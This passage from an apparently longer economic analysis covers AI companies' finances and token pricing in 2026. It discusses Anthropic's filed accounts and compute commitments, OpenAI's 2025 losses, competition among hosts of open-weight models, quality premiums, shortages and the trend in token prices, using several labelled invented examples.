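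Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, much larger than its operating loss. According to Strauss and O'Reilly, $94.3 billion of the net loss comes mainly from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the shares it owed these lenders, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss. This accounting loss doesn't affect the cost of a token or the revenue from it.

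The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz goes to the other extreme in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), calling the company profitable because its cash flow was $3.9 billion in the first half. By the end of September, operations had brought in $6.6 billion. Share-based pay and donations, which used no cash, explain part of the difference between this and the $1.3 billion operating loss. Another part is the $2.4 billion of interest Anthropic earned on its cash and investments, most of which was money from investors. Anthropic was not running out of money, but much of its cash flow did not come from selling tokens for more than they cost.

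### OpenAI's 2025 accounts

OpenAI has not filed accounts with the SEC, but the journalist Ed Zitron made its audited figures for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. According to the summary in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. That is an operating margin of −160%.

The closest comparison is with Anthropic in the first half of 2025, when it had an operating loss of $2.1 billion on revenue of $1.2 billion, a margin of about −180%. A year later its margin was −4%. Because a company's margin can change this much in a year, OpenAI's 2025 result is very weak evidence of how it is doing in late 2026.

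About 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue, and about half of all its costs, went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing and one of its investors. These percentages are not enough to calculate a gross margin, because they do not show how much of the $34 billion was cost of revenue. Microsoft and another investor, SoftBank, also provided about 9% of OpenAI's revenue. Some of the prices behind both its costs and its revenue were therefore agreed between companies with an interest in each other's success.

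The figures for the two companies differ in what they measure and in who has checked them.

| Figure | Value | How reliable | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's margin after the cost of serving customers, first half of 2026 | 85% | Calculated from Herrera and Kahn's report of an unaudited figure | Training, cloud providers' cuts, possibly free users |
| Anthropic's gross margin, spring 2026 | About 50% | Internal figure, reported by Futurum Group | Training; the other exclusions are unclear |
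| Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, third quarter of 2026 | 15% | Filed, unaudited | Share-based pay and donations |
| Anthropic's operating margin, third quarter of 2026 | −3% | Filed, unaudited | Interest and changes in the value of notes |
| OpenAI's operating margin, 2025 | −160% | Audited, known from press reports | Interest and changes in the value of notes |

### How quickly a model must pay for itself

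Anthropic's accounts suggest that selling tokens from a finished model is very profitable, and that making the next model uses up the profit. Whether the whole business pays depends on how long each model keeps earning before a better one replaces it. The simplest test is the payback time:

months to pay back = training cost ÷ (monthly revenue − monthly serving cost)

Larkspur sells $10 billion of tokens a year, or $833 million a month. It spends half of that on serving them, which leaves a gross profit of $417 million a month. Suppose it spent $3 billion training its current model. The table shows how long Larkspur would take to earn that back, and how much it would make or lose after the cost of training if a rival's better model ended the model's sales after six or twelve months.

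| Invented figures | Gross margin | Months to pay back | Result if sales end after 6 months | Result if sales end after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prices and volume | 50% | 7.2 | −$0.5 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Prices 10% lower | 44% | 9.0 | −$1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Prices 25% lower | 33% | 14.4 | −$1.8 billion | −$0.5 billion |
| Twice the volume, original prices | 50% | 3.6 | $2.0 billion | $7.0 billion |

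At a 50% gross margin, the same model loses half a billion dollars if it stays competitive for six months and earns two billion if it stays competitive for twelve. Gross margin alone is therefore not enough to judge whether a model company has a good business.

The formula understates Larkspur's payback time because it counts all the gross profit from the new model towards the cost. Larkspur would still have sold some tokens from its old model if it had trained nothing, so only the extra profit should count. If the old model would have brought in half as much gross profit, the payback time doubles to 14.4 months. On the other hand, sales rarely stop immediately when a better model appears, and some of what a company learns in training one model makes the next one cheaper to develop.

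It is hard to measure how long a real model stays competitive, but the signs point to months rather than years. According to Sacra, companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new releases change which model is better at a task. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter partly because its models were, for a time, weak compared with its rivals'. Users disliked three successive versions of Opus, one of its main models, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also reads the S-1 as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve its own successors. If that is right, training is a fixed cost in that it does not grow with the number of tokens sold, but the company has to keep paying it.

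Rapid growth makes the payback almost impossible to see in annual accounts. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a short analysis for the research group Epoch AI, finds that OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year. If a company quadruples its training budget every year, starting from $1 billion, and each model earns twice its training cost in the following year, then in the second year the company earns $2 billion from its first model and spends $4 billion on training the next.

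| Invented figures, $ billion | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4, budget stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross profit from last year's model | 0 | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Cost of training next year's model | 1 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Profit for the year | −1 | −2 | −8 | 16 |

Even if every model earns back twice what was spent on it, a company can report growing losses until its training budget stops growing. OpenAI's loss in 2025 would be consistent with this pattern, but equally with models that never earned back their cost. A profit can also mislead, because a company that cut its research today would look very profitable for as long as customers kept buying its current model.

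### Paying for capacity in advance

Anthropic usually has to order computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it. If it orders too little, it has to buy short-term capacity at a premium, as it did in the third quarter, or turn customers away. If it orders too much, it pays for capacity that brings in no revenue.

How much server capacity to book in advance depends on how much more it costs at short notice. Suppose that a server costs $1 an hour under a long-term contract, whether or not Anthropic uses it, and $1.50 an hour when rented at short notice. Booking one more server in advance costs $1 an hour, while waiting costs, on average, $1.50 multiplied by the chance of needing it. Booking is therefore cheaper only if that chance is more than two in three. At these prices, a sensible buyer would not book enough to cover all possible demand, so a large short-term bill in one quarter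 does not by itself indicate bad planning. But if short-term capacity may be unavailable, waiting can also mean losing a profitable sale, which makes early booking more attractive.

Forecasting that chance is very hard for a company whose revenue grew more than twelvefold in a year. A company that orders enough servers for sales to quadruple will sell 25% less than it planned if sales only triple.

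By November 2, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, almost all of them for compute and infrastructure. According to Sacra, about $447.5 billion of this falls due before 2031, including $69.8 billion in the twelve months to September 2027, and nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. Parekh lists some of the largest contracts, including about $161 billion for five-year leases of systems built on Google's chips, through the chip company Broadcom.

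The Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026) reported that about $213.8 billion of the total, or 24%, carries termination rights or conditions that must be met before the arrangements take effect. The conditions include the partner obtaining finance, the site being ready and regulators giving approval. Anthropic therefore doesn't control every possible cancellation, since a bank that refused to finance a data centre could end a contract Anthropic wanted to keep. Tully, working from the October filing, found that 70% of seven contracts worth $630 billion were non-cancellable, so a similar share, 30%, could be cancelled. Some agreements for capacity already in use can also be ended early. According to SpaceX's prospectus, cited by Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either company can end the arrangement with 90 days' notice.

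Anthropic can afford the $69.8 billion of compute it has booked for the next twelve months. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, before the money from its share sale. Its profit, however, depends on selling that compute. The $69.8 billion is 1.8 times its compute spending at the third quarter's annual rate. To keep earning $1.72 of revenue per dollar of compute, Anthropic would need about $120 billion of revenue over those twelve months. Sacra estimates that its revenue was running at $80 billion a year at the end of October. This comparison is rough, because lease payments do not always fall in the same period as the expense, and Anthropic may buy more capacity in the meantime.

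Commitments up to the end of 2030 average about $105 billion a year. Suppose that Anthropic spends that much on compute every year and $45 billion on everything else, and that it would earn $240 billion a year if paying customers used all the capacity set aside for them. Its operating profit is then

operating profit = $240 billion × utilisation − $150 billion

The $105 billion comes from Anthropic's commitments, and the other figures are invented. Still, 75% utilisation gives about $1.71 of revenue per dollar of compute, close to the third-quarter result.

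| Utilisation | Revenue, $ billion | Operating profit, $ billion | Operating profit with prices 20% lower, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 216 | 66 | 23 |
| 75% | 180 | 30 | −6 |
| 60% | 144 | −6 | −35 |
| 50% | 120 | −30 | −54 |

A drop in utilisation from 75% to 60% eliminates the profit, and so does a 20% price cut at 75% utilisation. After that price cut, Anthropic would need 78% utilisation to break even. At 50% utilisation, cancelling contracts for 24% of its compute, all of it idle, would save about $25 billion a year and reduce the loss from $30 billion to $5 billion. But Anthropic would have to notice the weak demand before those contracts took effect.

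At the end of September, Anthropic's customers were contracted to pay it another $13.8 billion, about a fifth of the compute commitments it had due over the following year. Herrera and Kahn report that many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. The five largest supplied about 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so if one of them left or cut its use, a noticeable amount of capacity could sit idle. Anthropic has been offering large customers lower prices in return for multi-year minimum spending, which passes some of this risk on to them.

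Suppliers bear some of the risk too. According to Cape Fear Advisors, one financing company borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic, and Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of that debt. Dina reports that Broadcom is now backing a $63 billion chip deal. If Anthropic could not pay, Broadcom would take some of the loss.

These arrangements also make Anthropic's return on invested capital uninformative for now. Its capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million, because other companies owned most of the hardware it used. Like Larkspur with rented servers, it could report a very high return on little capital and still be paying its suppliers too much or too little. Anthropic is now beginning to buy chips for dedicated data centres that others operate, and Tully notes that chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost. As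 more of this equipment appears on Anthropic's balance sheet, investors will be able to compare its profit with the capital needed to earn it.

### The case for publishing token figures

Strauss and O'Reilly argue that investors still cannot tell whether this capacity will earn a return. The S-1 gives revenue and total compute expense, but not how many tokens Anthropic processed for customers, what it earned or spent per token, or how much of its contracted capacity had been delivered and how much customers were using. They want the SEC to require these figures, defined the same way for all AI companies.

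Their model is the oil and gas industry. The SEC already makes oil and gas companies disclose their output of each fuel, its average selling price, and the cost of producing a barrel of oil or the equivalent amount of gas, so investors can see whether a producer's revenue rose because it pumped more or because the oil price went up. Anthropic's investors have no such breakdown. Its revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, which could mean that customers bought 47% more tokens at the same average price, or three times as many at about half the price. In the second case, volume would have to grow much faster just to keep revenue steady, and the argument that tokens are becoming a cheap commodity would look much stronger.

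The main difficulty is that tokens are less uniform than barrels of oil. The average price across all tokens could fall without any price cut if customers started using the cache, as in the lawyer's example, or switched to a smaller model. A useful rule would have to separate cached input, other input and output, and preferably models of different sizes. Oil producers already report oil and gas separately, so the differences between tokens are a reason to report more detail rather than nothing.

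Companies could also object that publishing the figures would help their rivals and largest customers bargain. This concern is reasonable, because Parekh already expects OpenAI to set its prices with Anthropic's published margins in mind, and a cost per token would give OpenAI a more exact target. But the pressure on sellers' margins would benefit their customers. Disclosure would also hurt each company less if every model company had to publish the same figures, as Strauss and O'Reilly propose.

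They also ask for details of Anthropic's dealings with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which invest in it, sell its models and supply its computing. Anthropic does not disclose how much it earns through each company or pays each one, and as of early November it had not filed its computing contracts with them. Strauss and O'Reilly think existing SEC rules largely cover this gap, because companies must file contracts on which their business substantially depends. These details matter almost as much as the token counts for calculating the margin on tokens, because a supplier that is also an investor could charge less for computing and recover the difference through the value of its shares, making serving customers look cheaper than it is.

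Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers report how they allocate their computing, so that the public can follow how fast the technology is advancing. The same figures would also help investors separate the cost of serving customers from the cost of research. Anthropic's first annual report as a public company should include audited results for 2026. Cape Fear Advisors explains that the auditor will then have to name the matters it found hardest to check, and expects these to include revenue recognition and long leases.

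## How competition sets token prices

Anthropic spent about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers in the first half of 2026. How long it can keep that margin depends on what its rivals charge and how good their models are. Competition is easiest to observe among hosts, because dozens of them sell the same models.

### Dozens of hosts, one model

The standard theory of price competition goes back to the nineteenth-century French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Suppose two hosts run the same model at a cost of $1 per million tokens, and both charge $1.50. If buyers see no difference between them and can switch freely, a host that drops to $1.49 wins every customer. Its rival then does better at $1.48, and so on until both charge $1. In Bertrand competition, two sellers are enough to push the price down to marginal cost. This result also requires that each seller can serve every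 customer and that the sellers have the same costs.

Switching is easy on a router, where a customer can change hosts by changing a setting. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (which trades as Z.ai), is a good test case. Soon after the model's release on August 18, 2026, OpenRouter's *GLM 5.3* listed a single offer, at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. A later listing, OpenRouter's *Z.ai*, has 49 offers. Twelve are at exactly those prices, 26 are cheaper, ten are more expensive, and one has a lower input price but a higher output price. Output prices range from $1.40 to $6.60.

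So competition lowered the price but did not produce a single price, partly because the hosts are not selling quite the same thing. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* covers 28 offers from 24 companies. For each offer, it gives the average cost of a task from the firm's Intelligence Index and an estimated time per task, based on the host's speed in separate tests. The average cost ranges from $0.45 to $34.52 per task. The table shows seven of the offers.

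| Offer | Cost per task | Minutes per task | Failed requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiverse Computing | $0.45 | 23.7 | 0.9% |
| Bitdeer AI | $2.22 | 6.6 | 0.0% |
| Supernova, 4-bit | $2.22 | 11.3 | 0.0% |
| DeepInfra | $2.39 | 26.7 | 1.0% |
| Parasail | $4.92 | 9.3 | 7.8% |
| Baseten, fast | $9.52 | 6.6 | 18.9% |
| Supernova, 4-bit, fast | $9.85 | 5.6 | 0.0% |

Supernova charges more than four times as much for its fast version as for its slower one, and the fast version finishes in half the time. Speed is expensive to produce, but McDougall and Sankaralingam calculate that a seller also earns 26% to 66% more profit by offering two speeds at different prices than by offering the best single speed. Competition can eliminate that gain. Bitdeer is almost as fast as Supernova's fast version at less than a quarter of the price, and Baseten's fast version costs four times as much as Bitdeer's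 and fails on almost one request in five. If buyers compared hosts as carefully as Bertrand's theory assumes, some of these offers would have few customers.

*You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen et al., 2026) measured how well price predicts accuracy, speed and availability by comparing the responses of competing hosts to the same questions. The study covered six older open-weight models, such as Llama 3.3 70B. For the same model, the most expensive host charged up to 8.8 times as much as the cheapest. More expensive hosts tended to be faster in all 21 of the larger comparisons, with a median correlation of −0.61 between price and response time. Price was almost uncorrelated with accuracy (+0.05) and availability (0.00).

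Accuracy on multi-step maths problems ranged from 40% to 75% across 11 hosts running the same model, Llama 3.3 70B. One host of that model did nearly as well as its rivals on general knowledge but very badly on multi-step reasoning. One possible cause of these differences is lower precision. A host can save money by storing the model's parameters in fewer bits, and six of the 28 GLM-5.3 offers do so openly. But hosts advertising the same precision could also differ sharply in accuracy, according to He and colleagues.

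Always choosing the cheapest host would have left a buyer more than five percentage points below the most accurate host in 5 of the 18 combinations of model and task. Always choosing the most expensive would have done so in 3. These tests were small, so some of the gaps may be chance, but the larger tests also found bad hosts. The researchers estimate that a buyer who tested the hosts first could typically have paid half the most expensive host's price for about the same accuracy. This saving would not exist if all buyers were well informed.

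Buyers also need to retest hosts over time. When the researchers repeated their measurements 13 and 43 days after the first round, prices had hardly changed, but the cheapest acceptable host had changed in 4 of 17 cases and then in 2 of 18. Some hosts had left the market, some had recovered from faults, and a few had become less accurate without announcing it. Buyers who don't want to keep testing have a good reason to stay with a host they trust, even at a higher price.

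Many hosts also copy the developer's price. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied hosts on AI Ping, a Chinese routing service, in the last quarter of 2025. For popular models, most prices were within 5% of the official one, while speed and reliability varied widely. Some hosts responded slowly to fewer than 0.3% of requests and others to nearly 5%. The researchers calculate that choosing among hosts still cut the cost of about 1.5 million requests to one model, Qwen3-32B, by 38% compared with the official price. Several of them work for AI Ping, which benefits if customers think they need help choosing. This interest is less likely to have biased their finding that prices are similar, because similar prices make a routing service less useful.

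Prices cluster in the same way for Zhipu's earlier GLM-5.1. TokenMonopoly's *Best value GLM 5.1 API providers* lists 21 sellers. Seven match Zhipu's price exactly, and 12 undercut it by at most 30% on the site's sample workload. For the same workload, the cheapest GLM-5.3 offer is about 85% below Zhipu's price, so price competition is much stronger for the newer model.

Hosts with the same list prices can also charge different amounts on average. Several GLM-5.3 hosts charge $1.40 per million tokens for new input and $0.26 for cached input. One of them found 97.5% of its input in the cache and so charged an average of $0.29, according to OpenRouter. Another found only 78% there and charged an average of $0.51. The difference probably comes partly from customers' habits and partly from how well each host keeps text in the cache.

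### When one seller has lower costs

Bertrand's result also changes if one seller can produce tokens more cheaply. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) gives an example with unrealistically large numbers. One provider charges 6 cents per token and has costs of 1 cent, while another charges 7 cents and has costs of 4 cents. If their answers are equally good, competition lowers the price only to 4 cents, because the second provider would lose money below that. The first provider has no reason to cut its price further, so it keeps a profit of 3 cents per token.

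The researchers designed a router that would set this price automatically. Providers bid for a stream of similar requests, the lowest bidder that meets the customer's quality standard wins, and the customer pays roughly the second-lowest bid. Because the winner's bid does not affect what it is paid, providers have no reason to bid above their cost. In tests with Llama and Qwen models, the price was sometimes close to the winner's cost and sometimes far above it, depending on the task and the quality required. When one provider had a large cost advantage, customers could pay more than under today's fixed prices.

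Hosts' costs differ considerably. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* reports that serving GLM-5.3 at 150 tokens per second per user costs as little as one-fifth as much on NVIDIA chips as on AMD chips. Hosts can also sell a cheaper kind of service. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debrief 128 Days Later* notes that a host can reach practically any price per token by changing the delay before an answer, the speed of the answer, and the length of text the model can handle.

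DeepSeek's prices in 2026 look much like the example of the low-cost provider. In April, it launched V4 Pro at $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Öffentliche LLM-API-Preise's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) shows that by May 7 it was charging a quarter of that. Artificial Analysis put DeepSeek's average price at 18 cents per million tokens, assuming seven cached input tokens and two new ones for every output token. The cheapest outside host charged 59 cents, so DeepSeek could have tripled its price and still been the cheapest.

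DeepSeek then raised the price. According to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*, the version released in August costs $1.32 for new input, $0.044 for cached input and $3.96 for output, which averages 69 cents. The gap between DeepSeek and other providers has almost disappeared. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* gives the cost per task as $1.77 from DeepSeek, $1.85 from Nebius and $1.86 from Novita. The theory predicts this for a low-cost seller that has stopped charging less than it needs to. It isn't proof, since the spring price may have been a promotion and DeepSeek's costs may have risen.

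SemiAnalysis' cost estimates give a rough idea of how far these prices exceed costs. A typical request from a programming agent has 88,000 input tokens, 95% of them cached, and 413 output tokens. At DeepSeek's August prices, the customer pays 1.1 cents for it, or 12.6 cents per million tokens. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of serving V4 Pro on NVIDIA's GB300 at 0.8 cents per million tokens, at a speed of 103 tokens per second. Doubling that to allow for servers being idle half the time, and multiplying by 1.7 for a host that rents its chips, gives a cost of 2.7 cents per million tokens, less than a quarter of DeepSeek's price.

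If these estimates are right, even a model that anyone can download sells for well above the cost of serving it on the best chips. Few hosts have those chips, and a host with older ones may be close to breaking even at the same price. That would explain why hosts with the best chips can charge so much more than their costs.

### Why a better model can cost more

OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the parameters of their leading models, so no host can undercut them by selling the same models for less. They can charge extra to the extent that their models make fewer costly mistakes.

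Suppose a cheap model costs $0.10 per task and succeeds 80% of the time, while a better one succeeds 95% of the time. Each failure costs the buyer $20, perhaps because an employee has to find the mistake and redo the work. With the cheap model, the buyer pays $0.10 plus an average of $4.00 for failures, or $4.10 per task. With the better model, failures cost an average of $1.00. The buyer therefore gains from switching as long as the better model costs less than $3.10 per task, 31 times the price of the cheap one. In general,

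highest price worth paying = price of the cheap model + (difference in success rates × cost of a failure)

The quality premium is the part after the plus sign, here $3.00. It does not depend on what the better model costs to run, and it shrinks quickly as the cheap model improves.

| Cheap model's success rate | Better model's success rate | Quality premium | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
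| 80% | 95% | $3.00 | $3.10 |
| 85% | 95% | $2.00 | $2.10 |
| 90% | 95% | $1.00 | $1.10 |
| 93% | 95% | $0.40 | $0.50 |
| 95% | 95% | $0.00 | $0.10 |

The premium also shrinks if both models improve at the same rate. If a new generation halves both failure rates, from 20% and 5% to 10% and 2.5%, the premium falls from $3.00 to $1.50, although the better model still makes a quarter as many mistakes. The premium halves again with each such generation, so the leader's advantage on any fixed task is eventually worth very little.

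Model companies can escape this by moving on to harder tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps that must all go right, and the cheap model gets each step right 98% of the time and the better one 99.5%. They complete the task 82% and 95% of the time, almost the same as in the example. On a task with fifty steps, they succeed 36% and 78% of the time. At $20 per failure, the premium rises from $2.68 to $8.28 with no change in either model. Failures on longer tasks usually cost more too, because they waste more work. The premium can therefore last if buyers keep finding longer and more valuable tasks for the models, and the cheap models remain less reliable on those tasks.

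Automatic checking works against the better model. If software can tell at once whether an answer is right, as tests can for some computer code, the buyer can try the cheap model first and use the better one only after a failure. With at most two attempts per task, this costs an average of 30 cents plus a fifth of the better model's price, counting the failures that remain. Using the better model from the start is cheaper only if it costs less than about 29 cents. The seller could still charge up to $3.10, but on only a fifth of the tasks. (This assumes that a task the cheap model failed is no harder than average for the better one. If it is harder, the better model is worth less as a second attempt.)

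The most a seller could charge is $3.10, and only if nobody else has a model that succeeds 95% of the time. Two companies with equally good models would have the same reason to undercut each other as two hosts do. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge $8 and $40 for their leading models, which suggests that each watches the other's prices. But Anthropic's gross margin suggests that competition has not pushed those prices down to cost. Two sellers may both decide not to cut prices if each expects the other to match any cut.

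### What a shortage does to prices

A host gains from undercutting its rivals only if it has spare capacity to serve the customers it wins. In a shortage the servers are full, so the price settles where demand for tokens equals the hosts' total capacity.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose buyers would use 500 billion tokens a day if tokens were free, and 100 billion fewer for each dollar added to the price of a million tokens. Producing a million tokens costs $1, with 80 cents going to servers and 20 cents to electricity and other running costs.

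| Capacity, billion tokens a day | Price per million tokens | Profit per million after paying for servers |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| 400 | $1.00 | $0.00 |
| 450 | $0.50 | −$0.50 |
| 480 or more | $0.20 | −$0.80 or worse |

At a capacity of 300 billion tokens, the price is twice the full cost, even if the hosts are identical and buyers switch freely. At 400 billion, the profit disappears. At 450 billion, the price falls to 50 cents, half the full cost, but the hosts keep their servers running because they have already paid for them and the price more than covers the 20 cents of running costs. When a shortage ends, the price can therefore fall too low for sellers to earn back their investment and stay there until demand grows or the servers wear out.

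There is good evidence that computing capacity was under pressure in 2026. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen et al., 2026) reports that OpenRouter's weekly traffic rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026. Some of that growth could come from OpenRouter becoming more popular, but other measures also suggest rising demand. *Position* cites a figure of about 140 trillion tokens a day for China in March 2026, roughly a thousand times the early 2024 level. It also argues that electricity supply now limits how many tokens data centres in some regions can produce. Anthropic's purchase of $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity in the third quarter is more direct evidence, because a company is unlikely to pay extra for computing it could easily get elsewhere.

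Token sellers do not necessarily keep the extra profit from a shortage. If every host is short of chips, chip owners can raise rents and take much of the gain. A model company that booked capacity years ago at a low fixed price gains from high token prices, while one that has to rent at short notice may gain nothing. If the shortage ended, companies renting by the month would pay less for chips as token prices fell, but Anthropic, with $895 billion of commitments, would go on paying the old rates unless it could cancel or renegotiate.

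Evans expects the shortage to ease and prices to drift towards cost. The shortage probably will ease in time, given how much sellers are investing. How far prices would then fall depends on how much usage grows as tokens get cheaper, and on whether buyers still pay more for better models, a premium that extra chips would not remove.

### Six years of falling prices

In June 2020, OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for GPT-3. By February 2025, Google was selling Gemini 2.0 Flash, a far better model, at $0.10 per million input tokens. Du (2026) tries to describe this 600-fold fall statistically in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If that means the price of computing halves every two years, "super" means that token prices fall faster than that.

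The study combines the prices of 318 models on OpenRouter on March 28, 2026, records of 3,237 models from Epoch AI, and 62 prices from 2020 to 2026 that Du collected by hand from price lists and industry reports. The estimates of how prices changed over time rest on 60 of those 62. The study sorts them into three tiers and fits a curve to each, assuming that the price falls by the same percentage every year:

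price after t years = starting price × e^(−λt)

The half-life, the time the price takes to halve, is 0.693 ÷ λ. For the economy tier, λ is 0.629, so the half-life is 1.10 years.

| Tier | Price per million input tokens | Prices in the sample | Half-life | Fall per year | Share of the variation the curve explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Below $0.50 | 23 | 1.10 years | 47% | 19% |
| Mid | $0.50 to $5 | 25 | 1.55 years | 36% | 31% |
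| Flagship | Above $5 | 12 | 3.59 years | 18% | 3% |

The curve explains almost nothing about the prices of flagship models. New ones sometimes cost less than their predecessors and sometimes far more, as when OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 at $75 per million input tokens in February 2025. Du thinks companies price these models by what buyers will pay for new abilities, which fits the quality premium. In late 2024, OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, an early reasoning model that worked through problems before answering. DeepSeek then released its reasoning model R1 at $0.55. Du infers that o1's high price reflected market power rather than cost. That is plausible, although R1's low price is evidence only of what R1 cost to run.

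The half-lives are given to two decimal places but are much less certain than that. Even in the mid tier, the curve explains less than a third of the variation. Sorting models by price is also a strange way to study how prices change, since a model line that gets cheap enough moves to another tier. The study applies its tier limits inconsistently, listing GPT-4 as an example of a flagship model but using the fall from its $30 to GPT-4.1's $2 to illustrate the mid tier.

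That fall took about two years, from March 2023 to April 2025, so the price halved roughly every six months. This half-life is much shorter than 1.55 years because it follows one company's main line of models, while the curve mixes many companies' models of different quality. The price of a fixed level of ability must have fallen even faster, because GPT-4.1 was better than GPT-4.

Du also uses a Chow test to look for a date when the pattern changed. The test checks whether two curves fit the data significantly better than one. The best-fitting date is May 2024 (F = 5.74, p = 0.005). In that month OpenAI released GPT-4o, which matched GPT-4 at $5 instead of $30, and DeepSeek entered the market with V2 at $0.14. Du concludes that improving technology drove price cuts before then and competition drove them afterwards.

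The timing of the break makes sense, but the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. The study tested every possible date and chose the one with the strongest result, and the ordinary p-value doesn't account for that search. With critical values that correct for it, an F-statistic of 5.74 is close to the 5% threshold. The sample also has only 16 prices before the break. The average price would fall without any company cutting its prices if the later part of the sample included more small models.

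The study's breakdown of the causes is less convincing. It attributes almost all of the fall in costs to better software and model design and none to hardware. That is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis' measurements, in which the same model cost 59 cents per million tokens on H100s and 8.2 cents on GB200s. Price lists are also poor evidence of costs, as *Position* acknowledges about its own price comparison, which does not account for quality, speed, caching or subsidies.

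### The price rises of 2026

The study's data end in March 2026, and some of the best-known sellers now charge more than they did then. Willison listed OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices in April. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives the price of Anthropic's Fable 5.1, released in September. OpenRouter's *GLM 4.5* gives the price of Zhipu's main model from July 2025, and *GLM-5 Scales Up* gives the price of the next generation. The table shows prices per million tokens, first for input and then for output.

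| Company | Earlier model | Later model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4: $2.50 / $15 | GPT-5.5: $5 / $30 | GPT-6.2 Astra: $8 / $40 |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: $5 / $25 | Fable 5.1: $10 / $50 | Fable 5.2: $8 / $40 |
| Zhipu | GLM-4.5: $0.60 / $2.20 | GLM-5: $1.00 / $3.20 | GLM-5.3: $1.40 / $4.40 |

GPT-6.2 Astra costs about three times as much as GPT-5.4, and Zhipu has doubled its output price since July 2025. These higher prices are for new and better models, not for the same products. Still, the leading companies charged more for their best models in a year of intense competition, as the erratic flagship prices of earlier years would suggest.

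Zhipu is a more surprising case because anyone can host its models. It charges more than twice the median for open-weight models of similar size, which Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3* puts at $0.53 for input and $2.10 for output. On OpenRouter, 26 offers for the model are below Zhipu's price, and the cheapest handles 31% of the model's tokens there. Zhipu could raise its own price, but customers could use the same model through a cheaper host.

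Among cheap models, the price of a given ability can fall very fast while the list price stays the same. DeepSeek charged $0.14 for input to V2 in May 2024 and to V4 Flash, its small model, in April 2026. Had the price halved every 1.10 years, it would have dropped to about $0.04. Instead, DeepSeek offered a better model at the same price.

Anthropic has also cut prices. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less than Fable 5.1, and according to AllMind, the company cancelled a planned increase in Sonnet 5's prices from $2 and $10 to $3 and $15. But Claude models from version 4.7 onwards split text into about 30% more tokens than earlier ones, according to the same page, which amounts to a less visible price increase. For the same text, $5 per million new tokens is equivalent to $6.50 per million old ones.

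Anthropic's filing gives the best indication of how lower prices affected its revenue. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), new model pricing and contractual discounts together reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, third-quarter revenue would have been about $17.6 billion instead of $17.0 billion, so they lowered it by about 3.4%. If prices fell by that much every quarter, they would be 13% lower after a year, compared with 36% to 47% in the two lower tiers of *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*.

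The same figure helps show how much of Anthropic's growth came from volume, which its accounts don't otherwise reveal. If the $600 million covers every price change, usage valued at the old prices grew by 52% in the quarter, slightly faster than the 47% growth in revenue. That would rule out a collapse in Anthropic's prices offset by soaring volume. But the calculation may miss customers who moved to smaller models or learned to use the cache, and one quarter during a shortage is weak evidence of what prices will be once capacity is plentiful.

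Margins can rise while prices fall, because a seller's margin grows whenever its cost per token falls faster than its price. Anthropic's margin after serving costs rose from about 12% to 85% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

### Price per token and price per completed task

Buyers want finished work, and the number of tokens it takes can vary as much as the price of each one. If the buyer notices failures and tries again until the task succeeds,

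cost per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate

Suppose an old model costs $10 per million tokens, uses 20,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time. Each attempt costs 20 cents and each completed task 33 cents. A new model costs $20 per million tokens, uses 15,000 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time. Each attempt now costs 30 cents, but a completed task still costs 33 cents, so the buyer is no worse off even though the price per token has doubled. If failures also take up an employee's time, the buyer is better off. The flagship price rises of 2026 may have lowered the cost per completed task, at least for difficult work.

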